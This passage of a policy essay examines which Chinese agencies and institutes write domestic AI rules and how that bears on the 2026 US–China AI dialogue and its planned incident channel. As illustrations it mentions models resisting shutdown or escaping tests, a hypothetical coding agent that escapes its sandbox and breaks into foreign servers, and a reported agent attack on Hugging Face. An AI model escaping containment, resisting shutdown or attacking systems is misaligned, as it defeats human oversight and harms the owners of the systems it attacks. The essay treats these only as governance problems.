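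Finally, language models can fill in thousands of rows quickly, but their errors may be hard to spot. A model might turn "took part in" into "drafted", or merge two officials named Zhang Zhen. It might also fill in a lead bureau from its training data when the document names none. That last error is especially bad because a claim the model learned from Sheehan's paper would then look like independent confirmation of it. Requiring an exact quotation for every row, and having a program check that the quotation appears in the source, would catch many of these errors, but not those where the model misinterpreted a real quotation.

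### Checking the map

A simple check is to have two people who read Chinese grade the same rows without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement will look better than it is. Suppose each coder marks 70 percent of the links as "influenced" and 30 percent as "drafted", and they agree on 80 percent of them. Even if they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would agree 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

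(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

So the coders achieved only about half of the possible improvement over chance. These figures are invented too, but a result like that would mean the definitions needed work. Two runs of the same language model are a poor substitute for two coders, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes.

The coders should also not know which theory is being tested. For claims about wording, a researcher could give them a provision and five earlier texts, one of which is the suspected source, with the authors' names removed. If the coders can't pick out the suspected source more often than chance, the resemblance probably isn't distinctive enough to support a claim of influence.

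Standards list their drafting organisations in the front matter, so a researcher could use them to test predictions of authorship. The researcher could hide the front matter of 50 standards, predict the drafting organisations from other clues such as press comments and committee posts, and compare the predictions with the lists. This would replace some of the invented factors in the odds calculations with measured ones. The measured factors would be better than guesses, although they might not apply to the CAC's rules, and the lists include honorary names.

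Interviews can uncover information that documents don't contain. The interviewer should ask an open question about where a clause came from before mentioning any candidate, because a polite adviser may agree with any suggestion. Interviewing people who are missing from the record would also help. If several of them wrote large parts of a rule, the map is seriously incomplete.

The hardest test is to predict who will write the next rule and publish the prediction before the rule appears. Signatories are easy to check, but some are too easy to predict. MIIT and the police ministry signed all four numbered orders, so anyone could guess that they will sign the fifth. SAMR signed two of the four, so correctly predicting whether it will sign would show more skill.

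Forecasters can score such predictions by squaring the gap between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, while someone who gives an 80 percent chance that SAMR will sign scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't.

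Predicting drafters is harder because the CAC may never reveal them. The planned TC260 standards on AI agents are better targets, since their prefaces will probably name both organisations and people. Besides the obvious lead institute, a good map should predict some of the less prominent specialists, and do so more accurately than a forecaster who copies the names from the previous standard.

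## Why authorship matters for a US–China agreement

The Chinese officials who lead AI talks with the United States come from the diplomatic and trade side of government, while the CAC and a group of technical institutes write most of the domestic rules. This makes little difference for some agreements. Two presidents can declare that humans should control nuclear weapons without the CAC. But a promise that companies will report dangerous incidents, or test their models in a certain way, only works if someone turns it into a rule that companies must follow.

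### Official contacts since 2024

| Date | Place | Chinese lead | US lead | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | National Security Council and State Department | Exchange of views |
| Nov 2024 | Lima | Xi Jinping | Joe Biden | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump | Agreement to start an intergovernmental AI dialogue |
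| 20–23 Sep 2026 | New York and Washington | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | First AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
| 23–25 Sep 2026 | Washington | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump | Continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Shenzhen | Xi Jinping | Donald Trump | Humans in military decisions, according to Bessent |

Accounts differ on what went wrong in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September 2026 talks, blames both delegations, describing them as generalists without technical capacity or authority over advanced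 models. It also calls this the main reason the channel didn't survive the change of US administration. That second claim is harder to accept, because new administrations drop their predecessors' projects for many reasons.

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. After the May summit, Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks and to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The talks started four months after the summit.

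*Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that Bessent, after meeting He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Beijing had not publicly accepted by the next day, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had by the end of the week, when Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

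The commerce ministry's spokesperson called the New York meeting the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The qualification matters because the earlier Geneva dialogue belonged to a different channel run by different people.

### The November round

It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). The talks were to take place during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings there, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to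 assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, covers that meeting but mentions no separate session for officials. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. That is weak evidence of a delay, because an editor could easily have reused wording from September. Officials may have held the dialogue as part of the leaders' meeting, postponed it, or met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

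### Negotiators and rule-writers

The table compares what the main Chinese ministries and agencies do at home with their announced part in the talks.

| Body | Domestic AI rules | Talks with the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign ministry | Signed none of the CAC's four numbered orders | Led in Geneva; announced the new dialogue in May 2026 |
| Commerce ministry | Signed none; runs export controls | Announced and explained the September talks |
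| CAC | Led all four | No announced role in 2026 |
| MIIT | Signed all four; led the ethics measures | No announced role in 2026 |
| Police ministry | Signed all four | No announced role in 2026 |
| NDRC | Signed two; probably leads work on the AI law | No announced role in 2026 |

Officials from the last four may have attended, since neither government has published a full list of delegates for September. But the public record shows no CAC role in the 2026 talks, even though the CAC wrote most of the rules that a Chinese commitment would have to fit.

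He Lifeng has much more authority than the ministry official who led for China in Geneva. He is a vice-premier and Politburo member in charge of trade negotiations with the United States. A promise from He Lifeng should therefore be worth more than one from a diplomat. Still, according to Asia Society, other leaders are responsible for most of the AI bureaucracy. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology policy, Zhang Guoqing has influence over MIIT, and Cai Qi sits above the CAC. He Lifeng would need their cooperation, or an instruction from Xi, to change what companies have to report.

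The American side has a similar problem. Bessent leads because he and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, already run relations with China, according to a senior US official in an Axios report that Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) summarised. The Treasury has never been a major AI agency, and Asia Society expects the department's small staff to be stretched. Both countries therefore chose their AI leads for their jobs in trade.

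Holding the talks in a trade forum also makes them easier to link to export controls. Stanciuc reports that the September talks excluded chips. But the Chinese commerce ministry runs China's export controls and speaks publicly for the trade consultations, so it could easily connect the two subjects later. In Washington, the Commerce Department controls chip exports while the Treasury leads the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

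### Choosing counterparts

The two governments need to decide what kind of talks they want before choosing who should talk to whom. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of testing methods and safety techniques, without trading concessions. They cite Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, where each side adopts a safeguard because it makes sense at home. They also discuss more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's, while the analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines.

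People who write tests would be good participants in an exchange of methods, but they couldn't agree to limits on their country's companies. A negotiation needs officials who can make commitments. Authorship matters most for parallel action, because it would produce little besides domestic rules and standards.

Asia Society calls the underlying difficulty an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing models have little power over companies, and the officials who could regulate those companies know little about testing. The best US example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for evaluating advanced models. It has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but they are voluntary and CAISI can't stop a release. Its position is also fragile. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new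 leader, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic.

China doesn't have a direct equivalent of the American and British AI safety institutes (AISIs). In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found that several government-linked bodies, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, did parts of those institutes' work, but none did all of it.

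In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which looks more like a counterpart. A June 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes, with a much smaller role at home. Asia Society agrees that it is a network rather than an agency. The association does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

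CnAISDA is connected to domestic rule-making through its members. They include Shanghai AI Lab, whose director chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and CAICT, which supplies one of the group's vice-chairs. An American who talks to the association could meet people who also help write Chinese standards. These connections don't give the association any power over those standards, but its members would know which proposals have a chance of being adopted.

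A network still might not be the right counterpart for every subject:

- **Testing before release.** TC260's working group is the natural choice, because it writes the standards. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin, suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the working group, has already called for ways to recognise other countries' evaluation results.
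- **Incident alerts.** The CAC and CNCERT matter most here. CNCERT handles computer emergencies, but Asia Society does not list it among the association's members.
- **Biological, chemical and nuclear misuse.** TC260's framework lists these dangers, but that isn't evidence that its writers can test for them. On the American side, the National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024. Asia Society doesn't identify a Chinese body that does the same.
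- **Military uses.** The drafters of the civilian rules would be of very little help. The armed forces have their own channels, and their internal rules leave far fewer public traces.

American restrictions also limit the choice of partners. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence belongs to the association and tests models, but in 2025 the United States added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. An official US partnership with the academy would be awkward, however good its researchers are.

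### Agreeing on terms

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese documents rarely specify which. For example, TC260's 2024 technical document on generative AI is titled *Basic Safety Requirements* in English, while the national standard that replaced it is titled *Basic security requirements*, although both Chinese titles use 安全.

In American debates, AI safety often means preventing a model from causing harm by accident or by acting against its developers' wishes, while security usually means protecting systems from attackers. A Chinese official may use 安全 for both, as well as for data leaks and content that threatens political stability. If the two governments agreed to report "AI 安全 incidents" to each other, China could reasonably report a chatbot that spreads banned political material. The Americans would probably regard that as censorship and start ignoring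 China's reports.

Knowing who wrote a rule lets a negotiator check how its authors have used a term before. The CAC's rules and TC260's earlier standards are mostly about content, but TC260's 2026 framework also lists cases of models resisting shutdown or escaping their tests. An American negotiator could propose those cases as a shared definition of a serious incident and cite the framework in support. Beijing would probably accept this more readily than a definition from Washington. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

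The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's announcement the same day called it artificial intelligence, as did Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun when he discussed the dialogue two days later.

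The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but many researchers use the term for future systems far more capable than humans. If a written agreement imposed a duty that covered only "superintelligence", a Chinese agency could accept it and then conclude that nothing Chinese companies make today falls under it.

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement is similarly ambiguous. He told CNBC in one sentence that humans should take part in "any military decisions", and in another that the agreement covered only "major" operations. The narrower version would allow an autonomous weapon to choose its own targets in a small engagement. Domestic drafters could at least ask which version their leaders meant, and would have to settle the matter before writing an order to military units.

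### Turning a promise into a rule

China's negotiators may sincerely promise something that no agency has the power or the wish to carry out. Four questions can help identify such promises early. Which agency would issue the rule? Does an existing law let it impose the duty? Has the agency accepted or rejected something similar before? Who would write the technical details?

Incident notification is a good example because both governments have already agreed to a channel. Suppose a Chinese company is testing a coding agent, and the agent escapes from its test environment and breaks into a foreign company's servers. A warning to Washington might have to pass through these stages:

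1. **The company reports the incident.** Since November 2025, CAC measures have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within hours. They cover attacks, faults and leaks. The company could argue that they don't cover an agent that damaged nothing in China.
2. **Specialists assess it.** CNCERT is the obvious body. It would need records from the company and probably help from people who understand the model.
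3. **The CAC decides how serious it is.** TC260's five risk levels are a possible starting point, but they grade AI applications, so someone would have to write a separate scale for incidents.
4. **Other agencies become involved.** The police could treat the break-in as a crime. The Ministry of State Security could want to keep it secret, especially if the agent had found something useful.
5. **A senior leader approves the warning.** Telling the United States about a Chinese failure is politically sensitive, so the CAC is unlikely to decide alone. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the CAC to reach Cai Qi and other top leaders quickly.
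6. **Somebody sends it.** This could be the commerce ministry, the foreign ministry or a new office. Public statements don't identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
7. **The Americans ask questions.** The answers would have to come from the company or CNCERT, so the sender needs a way to reach them at night and on holidays.

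He Lifeng's team could set up the phone line in the sixth stage fairly easily, but it is useless if nobody tells its operators about an incident. The CAC, perhaps jointly with MIIT and the police, could fix the first stage by clarifying that its reporting duty covers escaped agents. It might do this through a notice under existing law, without waiting for a national AI law. TC260 could write the scale for the third stage. The approval in the fifth stage is harder to arrange in advance, unless leaders agree to let officials report certain kinds of incident automatically.

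Speed matters because, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May, one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate act by the other. A message that takes two days to pass through five offices may arrive after the victim has blamed Beijing.

The CAC may not want a new reporting duty, since it dropped a similar one from the final rule on AI companions. That is only weak evidence of how it would view a duty to report escaped agents, because companion apps pose very different dangers and companies may simply have objected to the paperwork. A negotiator who knew about the deletion could ask the CAC why it dropped the duty before relying on a similar one.

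The American side of the channel also depends on companies. The June 2026 executive order on AI security invites developers to give the government early access to powerful models but doesn't require it. Bessent has said that laboratories are responsible for what their agents do, citing the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. China would want to know how quickly the Treasury would learn of another such attack.

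If the channel becomes real, some of the evidence should be public. A CAC notice defining AI incidents would be a very good sign, as would a TC260 project on grading them. Another speech about the importance of communication would be much weaker evidence.

### Official signals and personal views

Around the May summit, several Chinese experts published proposals for cooperation with the United States. AI Safety in China summarised them and warned that they did not represent government policy:

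- Xiao Qian wanted technical exchanges on evaluation, joint exercises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents.
- Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted to extend the nuclear statement to other countries and agree on more detailed red lines.
- Cai Cuihong wanted both countries to share methods for testing models, along with reports of safety incidents.
- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective AI governance.

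The three scholars' articles count as personal views on the scale of authority analysts use for Chinese texts. The think tank's essay has institutional backing, but a think tank can't commit the government either.

Four months later the two governments agreed to an incident channel much like the one Xiao and Cai had proposed. This doesn't show that the scholars had influence, since Bessent made the official proposal in New York, and hotlines are such a familiar idea that dozens of people probably suggested one. Their articles were still useful in May as a sign that people in Chinese policy circles could discuss the idea openly.

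The foreign ministry's statements carry more authority. In September the ministry rejected calls from American AI companies to slow development and warned against "spreading panic", according to Guancha. Xinhua reported that on 28 September a journalist asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough for global AI governance. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted to communicate through the dialogue but keep the United Nations as the main channel. An American who had heard a Chinese professor support a slowdown should not have expected Beijing to propose one that month.

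For predicting a technical rule, a remark by someone who helps write such rules can be more useful than an official statement from the foreign ministry, which doesn't write AI standards. If Zhou Bowen says in a speech that agents need a certain test, he is expressing a personal view, but TC260's working group could put that test into a standard. Readers therefore need to know both whose position a text represents and what its author can change.

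Official accounts of the Shenzhen meeting need the same care. Bessent is authoritative for the United States, but not for what Xi agreed to. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. Voice of America reported that the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks. The agreement may well be genuine, but until a Chinese official confirms the details, it is safest to describe it as an American account of a conversation.

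### Objections and replies

If Xi wants an agreement, the drafters at the CAC will not stop it. People disagree about how much detail the leadership dictates, but nobody doubts that it could overrule a bureau. The nuclear statement needed only the two leaders' agreement. Some people would conclude that Americans should ignore the drafters and talk only to the top leadership.

Leaders' approval alone achieves much less when companies have to act. As a small example, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue at the May summit, and their governments then took four months to hold it. If leaders ordered companies to report serious incidents, someone would still have to decide what counts as serious, and that decision could make the duty strict or almost meaningless. Knowing who drafts the rules is more useful for carrying out an agreement than for reaching one.

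Another objection is that the best-documented Chinese rules cover the wrong subject. The CAC's four numbered orders mostly deal with online content and consumer services. Skill in controlling news feeds doesn't prepare a bureau to discuss self-improving AI, and an American who chose contacts by tracing who wrote those orders could end up discussing biological weapons with officials who censor online content.

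This objection is largely right about military uses and partly right about other extreme risks. But the institutions behind the rules have widened their work. TC260 now covers agents and loss of control, CNCERT deals with cybersecurity emergencies, and companies already submit information about their models through the CAC's filing system. These institutions are far from ideal counterparts, but no other Chinese body clearly has both the expertise and the authority. A good account of who writes the rules would also show its gaps, so that negotiators know when they need other advice.

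Information about who writes the rules also goes out of date quickly. CNCERT organised the second version of TC260's framework, but the release notice for the third didn't mention it. The NDRC has gained influence since 2023. American institutions change at least as fast. Burns, for example, was at CAISI for four days. A list of names that was accurate at the Beijing summit could easily have been outdated by Shenzhen, embarrassing anyone who relied on it.

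Dated entries reduce this problem, and bodies such as TC260 last longer than most appointments. A negotiating team could also limit its checks to the ten or so offices that matter for the next meeting. That might take a researcher a few days, which is less trouble than discovering during the talks that the other side sent the wrong people.

The risk to scholars is more serious. Asia Society advises the United States to "map and engage" the network of Chinese AI safety experts and names several of them. The advice is sensible for officials who want competent counterparts, but a Chinese professor whom foreigners describe as a channel to the regulator could come under suspicion at home and lose the access that made the professor useful. Chinese officials can also more easily reject a proposal they associate with Washington.

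Using only public information reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A scholar may have mentioned a drafting role in one interview and a foreign fellowship in another, and a database that lists both can create an impression that neither interview gave. The people who keep such records should publish institutional links freely, but publish links to individuals only if they have already made their role public and the detail serves a clear purpose. They should leave out private meetings and guesses about who has influence, and keep interview sources anonymous, as Sheehan did with the CAC's advisers.

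These limits matter because the unpublished details are often the most informative. But it is usually enough for a negotiator to know which office can change a clause and to ask China to send someone from there. The negotiator rarely needs to know which professor suggested it.
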